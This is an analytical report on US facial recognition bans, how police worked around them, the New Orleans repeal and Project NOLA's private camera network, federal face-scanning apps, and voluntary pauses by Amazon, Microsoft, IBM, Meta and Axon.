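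Opposition continued in other forms. In Milwaukee in 2025, most council members objected to a police proposal to trade 2.5 million booking photographs and related records to a company for facial recognition licences. Such opposition can stop a particular deal without leading to a citywide ban.

The bans cover few people. The places in the table, excluding New Orleans, Baltimore and King County, had about 5.8 million residents at the 2020 census, or 1.8% of the US population. King County is excluded because its ban binds county agencies, including the sheriff, but not the Seattle police. Counting all of its residents would raise the share to 2.4%. Eleven of the 24 places are in Massachusetts or northern California, and most of the rest are liberal cities, so their councils' votes are weak evidence of what an average American city would do.

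### Searches by other agencies

Washington Post reporter MacMillan (2024) investigated whether police in cities with facial recognition bans were getting results from elsewhere, using documents from public records requests and confidential sources, including emails between police departments. The evidence on San Francisco was a report by the police themselves, which Brian Hofer of the surveillance watchdog Secure Justice had passed on.

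San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the ban, and none returned a match. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the board of "four separate requests" by two officers, but one covered both a robbery and an assault, making five searches. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* gives six without listing them, so five is the best-supported number.

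Officers requested four of the searches from a regional intelligence centre, which shares information among local, state and federal agencies, and the fifth from police in neighbouring Daly City. The first officer sent requests in May 2020. The department held no training on the ordinance until that September, 14 months after the ban took effect. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for the second officer, who asked for searches in June 2021, because a bulletin to all staff five months earlier had stated that they could not lawfully get facial recognition information from outside agencies.

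The second officer was trying to identify a man in a stabbing case. He had also circulated three alerts to other police. A San Francisco officer recognised the suspect 16 days after the first search request, so the failure of facial recognition did little harm to the case. A police spokesman told the Post that the requests had broken the ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department.

The Post found at least 13 sets of results, dating from May 2022 to January 2024, that Austin police had received from Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away with a Clearview subscription. Austin officers had explicitly requested at least six of the searches. For at least seven others, the documents contain no clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and his name spread among Austin detectives. "I was referred to you by our Robbery Unit," one wrote to him in December 2022.

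Some of these searches appear to have worked. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" when sent photographs of a man, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to Tyrell Johnson, then 20, as a suspect in an armed robbery. Johnson said he was innocent, but prosecutors cited a matching hand tattoo and clothing. Austin's police department said it had never authorised the searches and would review them.

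The suburb's subscription made Austin's ban easy to get around, because Austin's rules do not apply to Leander. Clearview forbids customers to share access outside their agency, and in 2023 it told them that it would restrict the export of results. The Leander officer could still copy pictures into an email, and he appears to have done so several times. Pittsburgh's council heard about the same problem before it passed its ban in 2020. Ricky Burgess, then a councillor, called the bill "window dressing" and warned that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania.

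### How much use the bans prevented

The counts of five searches in San Francisco and 13 in Austin are minimums. The San Francisco count relies on police reporting their own violations, and the Austin count relies on emails that reporters obtained. A phone request between detectives might leave no record. Court cases do not reliably reveal searches either, because prosecutors in most places do not have to disclose them.

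Police can also receive facial recognition results without asking for them. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the Post that the city's police commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers to other forces, some of which then ran the pictures through their own software. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Boudin had inside knowledge of the department's cases, but he did not say how many involved this practice. Mike Sena, the director of the regional intelligence centre, confirmed part of Boudin's account, saying that his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a hit. In 2020 the centre sent San Francisco police a facial recognition lead in a gun case. The police said that they had not requested it and had identified the suspect by other means. Unrequested results are lawful if the department logs them.

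Even so, the known searches are far fewer than an unrestricted department would run. Dallas police received approval for 94 searches in the first six months after their system went live, or about 16 a month, according to the Dallas Observer. Dallas has a third more people than Austin. At the same rate per resident, Austin would have run about 230 searches over the 20 months that the Post's documents cover. The Post found 13, about one-eighteenth as many.

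Hidden searches would therefore have to outnumber the known ones by 17 to one for Austin to match Dallas. That is possible but unlikely, because officers had to find a willing contact in another town and one man handled most of the requests. Even if the Post had found only one search in five, Austin's use would have been less than a third of the Dallas rate. Dallas is not an especially heavy user either, and its council members' only question about the figures was why police weren't using the software more.

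The five San Francisco searches produced no matches, but five cases are too few to show that the searches were pointless or to tell how much the ban hindered detectives. In Dallas, about 36% of approved searches produced a lead. If each San Francisco search had the same chance, all five would fail about 11% of the time (0.64^5).

The comparison with Dallas also assumes that Austin and San Francisco would have bought a system without their bans. San Francisco's police had already stopped testing one, and nobody knows when they would have tried again. The bans have probably prevented most searches by city detectives since those departments first wanted to run them, a period of at most seven and a half years in San Francisco and six and a half in Austin.

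### San Francisco's rules after 2019

San Francisco has kept its facial recognition ban while giving police more access to private security cameras. In September 2022 the supervisors voted 7–4 to let police request live access to the cameras under a policy due to expire after 15 months, according to Axios' *What your supervisor thinks about police surveillance* (2022). The San Francisco Police Department's *Q1/Q2 2026, Bi-annual Report* (2026) shows that police were still operating under that policy in the first half of 2026. The policy repeats the ban on facial recognition, so police still have no lawful way to search the additional footage for faces.

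Voters made a larger change in March 2024, when they passed Proposition E, a ballot measure proposed by Mayor London Breed. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the board, and may keep using it until the board rejects the policy. The measure also exempted police cameras and drones from the ordinance's approval process. The Controller's Office reads the drone exemption as covering facial recognition on video from vehicle pursuits. This would be the first real gap in the ban for the police department, though there is no public evidence that officers have used it. The Police Commission approved new drone rules on 14 October 2026, despite complaints that they protected privacy too little (Kafton, 2026, *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*).

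Secure Justice sued San Francisco in July 2024, alleging that police had outsourced facial recognition searches and had failed to submit 42 required policies for other equipment. In October 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed ending the right of private groups to bring such suits, which he called "baseless but costly", according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). His proposal would have left enforcement only to the district attorney and the city attorney, who also represents the police.

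That same month, the auditors reported that 31 technologies in use since before the ordinance still had no approved policy, including 22 that belonged to the police. In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page revision of the city's codes, which included cutting the surveillance audit from once a year to once every five years, according to Mission Local (2026).

In July 2026, the San Francisco Police Department still said on its website that facial recognition was banned, and it listed no report of further requests after the one covering 2020 and 2021. With fewer audits, a lack of reported violations will be weaker evidence that officers are complying.

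Austin, by contrast, has tightened its rules. On 23 April 2026, its council passed the TRUST Act, which requires city departments to get council approval before they buy or use many kinds of surveillance technology, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers* (2026). A draft published by the City of Austin (2026) lists facial recognition among them. The 2020 resolution already required a council vote to buy facial recognition, but it was a statement of policy, and the new act is an ordinance, which has more legal force.

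### Federal agents with face-scanning phones

These rules don't bind federal officers, because under the US constitution a city cannot regulate how federal agents carry out their duties. This limit became much more important in 2025, when immigration agents began using an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the picture with government photographs, including those that border officers take of travellers. If it finds a match, it can return the person's name and immigration information.

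The agents use the app much as police in South Wales use phones to check people they have stopped, but across an entire country. According to a Department of Homeland Security document, people cannot decline a scan, and the government may keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of US citizens. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago alleged that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. That figure is national and comes from the plaintiffs, but it is thousands of times larger than the 18 outside searches that the Post documented in San Francisco and Austin.

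A local ban can do little to stop federal agents from using facial recognition. Minneapolis barred its own departments from using it in 2021, with some exceptions, but federal agents scanned people's faces on the street with their phones during the immigration operation there in early 2026. The council could tell city police not to help the agents, but it could not stop the scans.

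## New Orleans, Virginia and California: restrictions that were repealed or expired

Most US city bans on facial recognition are still in force, but New Orleans repealed its ban after 19 months. Virginia ended a ban on local police use after 12 months, and California let a moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expire after 36 months. All three restrictions ended in 2022, when violent crime was high in much of the country. Rising crime was only part of the reason, at least in New Orleans, although the timing has made it the usual explanation.

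### Three restrictions and how long they lasted

| Place | What the restriction covered | In force from | Ended | Pause length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | All use by city police, including requests to other agencies | End of December 2020 | 21 July 2022, by council vote | 19 months |
| Virginia | Use by local police without the state legislature's approval | July 2021 | July 2022, when a new law replaced it | 12 months |
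| California | Facial recognition in police body cameras | January 2020 | End of 2022, by expiry | 36 months |

The New Orleans City Council passed its ban on facial recognition by 6 votes to 1 on 17 December 2020. A month earlier, after years of official denials, reporters had revealed that the FBI and the Louisiana State Police were running facial recognition searches for city detectives. Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, told the council that he "had no idea we even had access to this", according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). The ban covered these searches by forbidding city officials to obtain or use information from facial recognition. They could still use evidence containing such information if someone else had produced it without their knowledge or request.

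On 21 July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to lift the ban, and police first ran a search under the new rules on 21 October. If detectives obeyed the ban, they went nearly 22 months without the technology, about three months longer than the ban lasted.

Virginia's legislature paused the use of facial recognition by local police for 12 months after police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach used Clearview AI without city leaders' knowledge. The pause did not apply to the state police, who kept their access to the state's image system throughout, according to CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US*.

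California's moratorium lasted the longest but probably delayed the use of facial recognition the least. It left detectives free to search photographs from other sources, and Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, had already decided in 2019 not to put facial recognition in them. An attempt to make the moratorium permanent failed in the state senate in 2022. In 2025, Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* still listed California among the states that forbid live facial recognition, although the moratorium had expired.

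### The campaign for repeal in New Orleans

Homicide reports in New Orleans rose 67% over two years compared with the previous two, according to Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*. The city had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, more per resident than any other US city, according to Myers, in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. The police force had also shrunk to its smallest size in decades, so officials presented facial recognition as a way to get more out of the remaining officers.

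Mayor LaToya Cantrell, police leaders and the NOLA Coalition, a group of more than a hundred local businesses and organisations, pressed for repeal. They won over Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a councillor and had since become district attorney. He told the council that the technology "could be an amazing tool", according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023).

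Eugene Green, the councillor who led the repeal, first made a broader proposal in February 2022. It would also have allowed predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime, and characteristic tracking, which follows people through video by traits such as clothing or height. Green withdrew that version and introduced one that kept the bans on those two practices but lifted the bans on facial recognition and on cell-site simulators, devices that imitate phone masts to intercept signals.

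Supporters also argued that the technology was accurate enough if police used it carefully. Sergeant David Barnes told the council that several layers of human review would prevent misidentification, and that facial recognition could reduce wrongful convictions. But when councillor Lesli Harris questioned him, he could not say how often police had used it before the ban or what those searches had produced. The ACLU of Louisiana said in *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance* that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted having no evidence that it would reduce violence. The murder figures showed that the city had a serious problem but were not evidence that facial recognition would help solve it.

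Lobbying by suppliers probably mattered less in New Orleans than elsewhere. Dave reports that developers had increased their lobbying nationally, but accounts of the New Orleans campaign name the mayor, the police and local businesses. City detectives were also going to use software the state police already had, so the repeal did not depend on a new city contract.

### Cities where crime rose and bans survived

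Rising crime alone was not enough to end most bans. Homicides across the United States rose by nearly 30% in 2020. Austin and Portland, Oregon, both had record numbers of homicides in 2021 and kept their bans. Minneapolis passed its ban in February 2021, just after a year in which homicides there rose by more than half. Of the 23 cities and counties known to have adopted restrictions by the end of 2021, New Orleans is the only one known to have voted to weaken them in 2022. Baltimore's moratorium expired on schedule that year.

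The timing in New Orleans also fits the crime explanation poorly. The two years behind the 67% figure began in 2020, before the ban took effect, so homicides were already rising when the council passed the ban by a large majority.

New Orleans differed from other cities in several ways. Its murder rate was exceptionally high, whereas Austin's was still fairly low even in its record year. The mayor, the police and an organised business group all wanted the same change. Elections had also replaced five of the seven councillors since the ban, and Joe Giarrusso was the only member who voted both to pass it and to lift it. A single case isn't enough to separate these causes, but the crime wave seems to have given a well-organised campaign its opportunity.

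New Orleans did not restore its ban when crime fell, so a forecast that restrictions tighten again whenever crime falls would have been wrong here. By 2025, violent crime in the city was at historic lows, as in much of the country, according to Jeff Asher, a crime analyst quoted in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). Police were still asking for broader powers, and they and their allies now cited particular events, including the New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street that killed 14 people and the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail in May.

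### What replaced the bans

Under New Orleans's 2022 rules, a state intelligence centre in Baton Rouge runs facial recognition searches for the city's detectives, who were not given their own software. A detective investigating a violent crime must first exhaust other ways of identifying the suspect. A supervisor then checks that there is reasonable suspicion and sends the picture to the centre. Examiners there search a database of mugshots and other photographs, and at least two must agree before they return a match.

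The council added further limits on 4 August 2022. Police had to report their requests and the results, and could not use the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. Similar amendments had failed two weeks earlier because Helena Moreno, a supporter, was absent with Covid symptoms. The August proposal originally required a judge to approve each search, but judges objected that they didn't know enough about the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The council dropped the requirement and passed the rest unanimously.

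Virginia relied more on a technical standard. Local police could use only software that had scored at least 98% for accuracy across demographic groups in tests by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also needed evidence beyond a match to obtain a warrant. The warrant rule may protect suspects more than the accuracy rule, since even accurate software can return a lookalike when the right person is not in the database.

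California put no replacement in place when its moratorium expired.

### Fifteen searches and one arrest

The reporting rule made New Orleans unusually easy to study. For *'Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist'*, Ng (2023) obtained the police reports for nearly the whole first year after the repeal. Ng writes that no city had previously required such reports.

| Outcome of requests, October 2022 to September 2023 | Number |
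|---|---|
| Requests by detectives | 19 |
| Cancelled because police had already identified the suspect | 2 |
| Denied because the crime was not eligible | 2 |
| Searches run | 15 |
| Searches with no match | 9 |
| Searches with a match | 6 |
| Matches that proved wrong | 3 |
| Arrests | 1 |

The only arrest came in September 2023, 14 months after the council lifted the ban. None of the three wrong matches led to a false arrest. In one case, police identified the real suspect from monitored jail calls. In another, they learned that the matched man was not in the area at the time of the murder. All but one of the 15 searches concerned a Black suspect, which led councillor JP Morrell to call the system "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist".

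Fifteen searches in about 11 months is a low rate. Dallas police had approval for about 16 searches a month when their system was new, and New Orleans police ran about 30% as many per resident. Adjusting for the higher murder rate in New Orleans widens the gap. Repeal made facial recognition legal again, but New Orleans police still used it less than police in a less restricted city did within months of starting.

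Supporters defended the policy despite the low numbers. Rafael Goyeneche, who heads a local crime commission, said that the city had always intended facial recognition as "a tool of last resort", according to WWL's *Is NOPD's use of facial recognition software a bust?* He credited the rules with preventing false arrests. Green told Ng that even one solved crime in ten years would be a victory if there was no abuse. These are reasonable defences of a cautious policy, but the council had lifted the ban on the promise of a powerful tool against a wave of murders.

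The rules were probably only one cause of the low use. Investigators complained to federal auditors that the process was slow and often produced no match. Poor picture quality was another problem, and it caused the first search to fail. The low figures therefore don't show how often detectives would have used a faster service with better cameras, which a private organisation soon gave them.

### Project NOLA's live alerts

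Project NOLA is a nonprofit camera network that Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras, most of them on homes, bars, churches and other private buildings. According to The Washington Post, Lagarde used an $87,000 bequest in early 2023 to buy cameras that could recognise faces from about 700 feet away, though he has said elsewhere that his facial recognition system dates from 2022. About 200 of the network's cameras can now recognise faces, mainly in and around the French Quarter, the city's main tourist district.

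The system used live facial recognition to compare faces with a watchlist that Lagarde controlled. When it found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The 2022 rules allowed police to search for a particular suspect in a violent crime, but not to use facial recognition as a "surveillance tool" in public places. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said this was the first known case of police in a major US city widely using live facial recognition to make immediate arrests.

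Police combined several of the network's functions in a 2024 case. A detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures of the thief from a city camera. Lagarde searched for the man's clothing and found earlier video with a clearer view of his face. Facial recognition then produced a possible name, and the detective found social media photographs showing matching tattoos and obtained a warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist. A few days later a camera recognised him in the French Quarter, and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition.

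Sergeant Barnes disputed part of this account, saying that the detective had asked only for video, not for the suspect's location, and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerated his technology's role. Any exaggeration matters because the best-known measure of the network's use, at least 34 arrests since early 2023, comes from Lagarde's Facebook posts. The true number could also be much higher, since he says he publicises only a small fraction of his matches. Nobody outside the network can calculate its error rate without a full list of alerts, including those that led police to the wrong person.

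Even with that uncertainty, the private network had contributed to dozens of arrests by May 2025, including those of at least four people who faced only nonviolent charges. By that date, city records credited the state examiners in the official system with helping in one case that led to an arrest. Police included none of the private network's cases in their mandatory reports to the council. Anyone who relied on those reports would have concluded that facial recognition was of little use to New Orleans police.

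Williams, the district attorney, argued that a tip from Lagarde was no different from a call by a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. The comparison works for unprompted tips, but detectives often asked Lagarde to identify or find someone, and a neighbour cannot check every passer-by against a list of names. New Orleans police avoided local limits by using a system that belonged to someone else, as Austin detectives did when a suburban officer ran searches for them.

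On 8 April 2025, the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, ordered a halt to the automatic alerts to officers, about two years after they began. The Washington Post had begun requesting records about the alerts in February. Kirkpatrick supported live facial recognition but wanted the city to run it under clear rules.

### The attempt to legalise live scanning

Soon after the Post's report in May 2025, Green and fellow councillor Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance to authorise live scanning. It would have covered missing people and 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). Police could have contracted with Project NOLA or built their own system, with regular reports to the council. About 70% of residents reportedly supported police use of facial recognition in investigations, though this does not show they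 wanted constant street scanning.

The proposal prohibited the use of the data for immigration enforcement, but a Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August 2025 made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain requests from federal immigration agencies. A police officer might therefore have had to choose between breaking the city's rule and committing a state crime. Green said he trusted the police and the existing oversight. Morrell decided that the city's protections could not withstand the state law and said he would vote no.

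After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the ordinance without a vote. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* reports that his mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed more study, including of the new state law. In Vogel's *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance*, Edith Romero of Eye on Surveillance, the group that had campaigned for the original ban, credits a coalition of local and national organisations with the withdrawal. Both accounts can be true. The campaigners had opposed facial recognition for years, but the state law gave them an argument that did not depend on the software's accuracy or on how much people trusted the city's police.

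The New Orleans council ended its ban on retrospective search but did not legalise live scanning, even after police had used it for two years. Virginia let local police use facial recognition again but still bars them from live tracking, as do Maryland, Montana, Vermont and at least 19 cities in other states, according to Security Industry Association figures cited by The Washington Post. Opposition to live scanning has lasted longer in these places than opposition to searching a photograph after a crime.

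Public opposition is not the only reason that live scanning has been rare in the United States. Stanley (2026) recounts in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that police in Tampa, Florida, tried it in 2001 and stopped because it did not work. Their logs showed that the system had not identified anyone in the police database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never switched it on, which Stanley attributes to the likely public reaction. He works for the ACLU, which opposes live scanning, so his reading of the cities' motives deserves some caution.

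### Use after the pause

Kirkpatrick's order stopped the automatic alerts to officers but not other uses of the network. In December 2025, Lagarde told NPR (*Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*) that Project NOLA still ran searches for state and federal agencies. It also sent city police what he called "unsolicited" tips when its cameras spotted people officers were looking for. About 250 people were then on its "hot lists", and the system produced hundreds of hits on busy days.

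Officers asked for some of the help. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025, seven months into the pause. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Stanley, who published the findings in April 2026, considers it reasonable to assume that the practice continued, but this is an inference because Wollenweber received no later records. The police department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint about the officers, saying that sending photographs to Project NOLA did not count as "use" of facial recognition.

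City politics have since shifted back towards the technology's critics. Moreno, who co-wrote the 2020 ban and opposed its repeal, is now mayor. In September 2026, New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No"*). But the number of Project NOLA cameras was still growing that summer, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The city can forbid its officers to ask for matches, but it does not own the network, and state and federal agencies can keep using it.

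## Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and Axon: companies that held back facial recognition

Between 2019 and 2021, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and Axon stopped or limited their facial recognition business, though no law ordered them to. A company can switch off its own product, whereas New Orleans could not switch off Project NOLA's cameras. A company's decision can also affect every city in a country at once, which no council vote can do. But the company can reverse it without a vote, and customers who still want the technology can look for another seller.

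### What each company promised

| Company | Date | Wording | What it left open | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon | 27 June 2019 | No "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" | Research, and software that finds faces to blur them | Trial with Edmonton police from December 2025 |
| IBM | 8 June 2020 | "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | Systems built for a particular customer | Won a UK government contract that includes face matching in 2023 |
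| Amazon | 10 June 2020 | "a one-year moratorium on police use" | Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | Extended in 2021 with no end date |
| Microsoft | 11 June 2020 | No sales to US police departments "until we have a national law in place" | Federal agencies and police abroad | Written into the terms of its cloud services |
| Meta | 2 November 2021 | "We're shutting down the Face Recognition system on Facebook" | Identity checks and fraud prevention | Facial recognition back for those two uses since 2024, none launched in its glasses |

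### Four days in June 2020

IBM moved first, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company had left the general-purpose facial recognition business and opposed the technology's use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). He proposed "a national dialogue on whether and how" police should use the technology, according to CRN's *Arvind Krishna*, but did not call for a ban on police use.

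Amazon followed two days later with a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing images. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not explain the timing. The protests probably determined the date, but the ACLU had led a coalition against Amazon's sales of the service to police since revealing them in 2018. "It took two years for Amazon to get to this point," said Nicole Ozer of the ACLU's Northern California branch in the organisation's statement on the pause (ACLU, 2020).

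Microsoft made its announcement on 11 June, the day Austin's council passed its resolution. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company's president, Brad Smith, told The Washington Post that Microsoft had not been selling facial recognition to police and would not do so until there was a national law.

Amazon and Microsoft had both tied their restraint to action by Congress. Amazon hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Congress passed no such rules that year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. If the pause is still in force, it has lasted six and a half years instead of the one year first announced. A promise to wait for legislation may last a long time if legislators can't agree, whether or not the company intended it to.

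### The exceptions

Amazon's terms of service later narrowed the pause to police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, and exempted searches for missing people. Other Rekognition features stayed on sale to everyone. In early 2024 the Justice Department's AI inventory showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to sort through images and video. The entry mentioned weapons, explosives and nudity but not facial recognition, so it is weak evidence that federal agents got around the pause.

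Microsoft's promise covered police departments in the United States but did not mention federal agencies. This mattered because emails the ACLU published the same month showed that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Microsoft was stricter about resellers. The terms of its Azure cloud forbid the use of facial recognition "by or for" a US police department, so another company cannot build a product for those departments on Microsoft's facial recognition without breaking the terms.

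IBM's exception was the most valuable. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract for a Home Office system that matches fingerprints and faces for British police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was not a general-purpose product and could not carry out mass surveillance. That is a fair reading of the letter's wording, but many people who read the headlines in 2020 would have been surprised that it allowed IBM to sell face matching for police work.

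### How much police business the companies gave up

From the start, some campaigners called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). The evidence on sales mostly supports them.

Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the office had paid about $700 to upload its mugshots and was paying about $7 a month for searches, and that its deputies had run more than 1,000 searches in a year. The other well-known customer, Orlando's police, had already stopped using the service after technical problems. Amazon never published a list of police customers, so there may have been others, but at $7 a month, a thousand sheriff's offices would have brought in only $84,000 a year in search fees. Microsoft said it had no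 police sales. There is no comparable figure for IBM.

Most police departments bought from specialists instead. At the time of the three announcements, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described them as largely symbolic and named Vigilant Solutions, Cognitec, NEC, Rank One Computing and Clearview AI among the actual suppliers. She was reporting on the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, in which police had used a DataWorks Plus system with algorithms from NEC and Rank One. None of these suppliers joined the pause.

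Amazon's pause led the Oregon sheriff's office to stop using Rekognition. It probably delayed the use of facial recognition by US police as a whole very little. Searches of Clearview grew slowly in 2020 and 2021, but the lawsuits and local bans of those years explain that better than the absence of companies that had sold little to police.

The critics' argument about motive is weaker. Losing little revenue does not show that a company acted only for publicity, and Amazon had resisted the ACLU's campaign for two years when giving in would have cost just as little. It may have resisted to protect future sales, or the principle that customers decide how to use its cloud. The small loss of revenue does help explain why the companies could keep their promises so easily.

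### Facebook deletes a billion templates

Facebook used facial recognition to suggest the names of people in uploaded photographs. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down. By then, more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Digital Trends reports that the company deleted more than a billion people's face templates after growing criticism from privacy advocates and regulators. Meta had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action under the Illinois biometric privacy law, so keeping the feature was a financial risk.

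Facebook could still recreate the deleted templates, because it kept the photographs and, according to The New York Times, the recognition software. However, laws such as the one in Illinois would require it to get people's consent first.

When Meta announced the shutdown in 2021, it still described facial recognition as useful for verifying identity and preventing fraud, and it later brought the technology back for these uses. In October 2024, just under three years after the shutdown, it began testing two tools. One compares faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures to catch scams that use a famous person's image. The other lets people who are locked out of their accounts record a video selfie, which the software compares with their profile picture. Meta said it deleted the face data after each comparison. In 2025 it extended the tools to Britain and the European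 Union.

Neither tool tells one user who another person is. The account check is a one-to-one comparison, like face unlock on a phone. Meta therefore resumed using facial recognition to protect the person being scanned after about three years, but Facebook's automatic name suggestions have been gone for more than five years.

### Names in smart glasses

Meta has considered bringing back face identification in a more intrusive form. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that the company was developing a feature called NameTag for its Ray-Ban camera glasses, which would tell wearers who was in front of them. According to MacRumors (2026), Meta was considering whether to limit the feature to people the wearer knew through its platforms or to include strangers with public accounts, such as on Instagram. Neither version would have identified everyone.

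Opposition began before the product existed. On the day of the report, the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission to keep the feature off the market. In March, three senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that the feature might help blind people but doubted that Meta would protect privacy (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

In June, WIRED found that Meta had already put much of the system into its Meta AI app, which was on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that one AI model detected a face, a second cropped it and a third turned it into a template for the app to compare with a database on the phone. The app would also have stored the faces it failed to recognise. Parts of this code had been in the app since January, a month before the public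 heard of the plan.

Meta removed nearly all of the code the day after WIRED's report. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, had said that "the feature does not exist", and afterwards called it "purely exploratory". Both statements are defensible because no customer could use the feature, but Meta had shipped three working models to millions of phones, which companies don't usually do for an idea they have barely considered. Meta did not answer WIRED's questions about why it had removed the code or whether it had planned the removal before the story. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the report prompted the removal.

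A month later, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, publicly argued for the feature. He said that blind users most often asked to know who was in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries wanted help remembering people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). These users, he said, wanted to recognise people they already knew and had not asked for a central database of faces. Recognising people the user already knows is the narrower of the two options Meta had considered in February, and it is much harder for critics to oppose.

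Meta announced new glasses at its annual conference in September, including a model without a camera, but *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists no facial recognition among the products. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that in October two of the senators sent Meta a wider set of questions about the glasses and gave it until 25 November to reply. As of early December, Meta was not known to have launched face identification in its glasses.

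This opposition has so far delayed the feature briefly or not at all. The Times had reported only that Meta might launch it as early as 2026. If Meta would otherwise have launched it at the September conference, the delay by December is a little over two months. The delay could grow, or Meta could launch the feature in the spring, with blind people as its first users.

### Axon's body cameras

Axon, which makes police body cameras and Taser stun guns, had much more control over its market. It had worked with over 18,000 law enforcement agencies worldwide, and by its own count 48 of the 79 major city forces in North America (61%) were customers (Ingber, 2019, *Major Police Body Camera Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software*). That count may include some forces that bought other Axon products instead of body cameras.

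Axon set up an ethics board in 2018, after buying two AI firms. In its first report, the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board wanted the technology to be far more accurate, and to perform equally well across races and sexes, before anyone deployed it. Axon accepted the advice the day the report came out. Rick Smith, the chief executive, said that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

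The board was not fully independent. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* reports that Axon chose its first members and paid each up to $15,000 a year. The decision was not permanent either. EFF welcomed it but quoted the words "at this time", and the board planned to revisit the question as the technology improved. In 2022 nine members resigned over Smith's plan to put Tasers on drones in schools, so most of the people who had given the advice had left before Axon changed course.

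On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition. Up to 50 officers took part in the test, the first of the product by any police force, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025) reports that the cameras checked faces against a "high risk" watchlist of about 7,000 people. Officers on patrol received no alerts, and staff reviewed the matches later. A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the test by three weeks, though it is unclear whether they got the extension, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

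The trial started 77 months after Axon's decision, so the company's voluntary pause lasted more than twice as long as California's 36-month moratorium on the same use. The pause was longer still for ordinary customers, because Axon had promised not to sell the feature and the trial, which involved 50 officers, did not put it on general sale.

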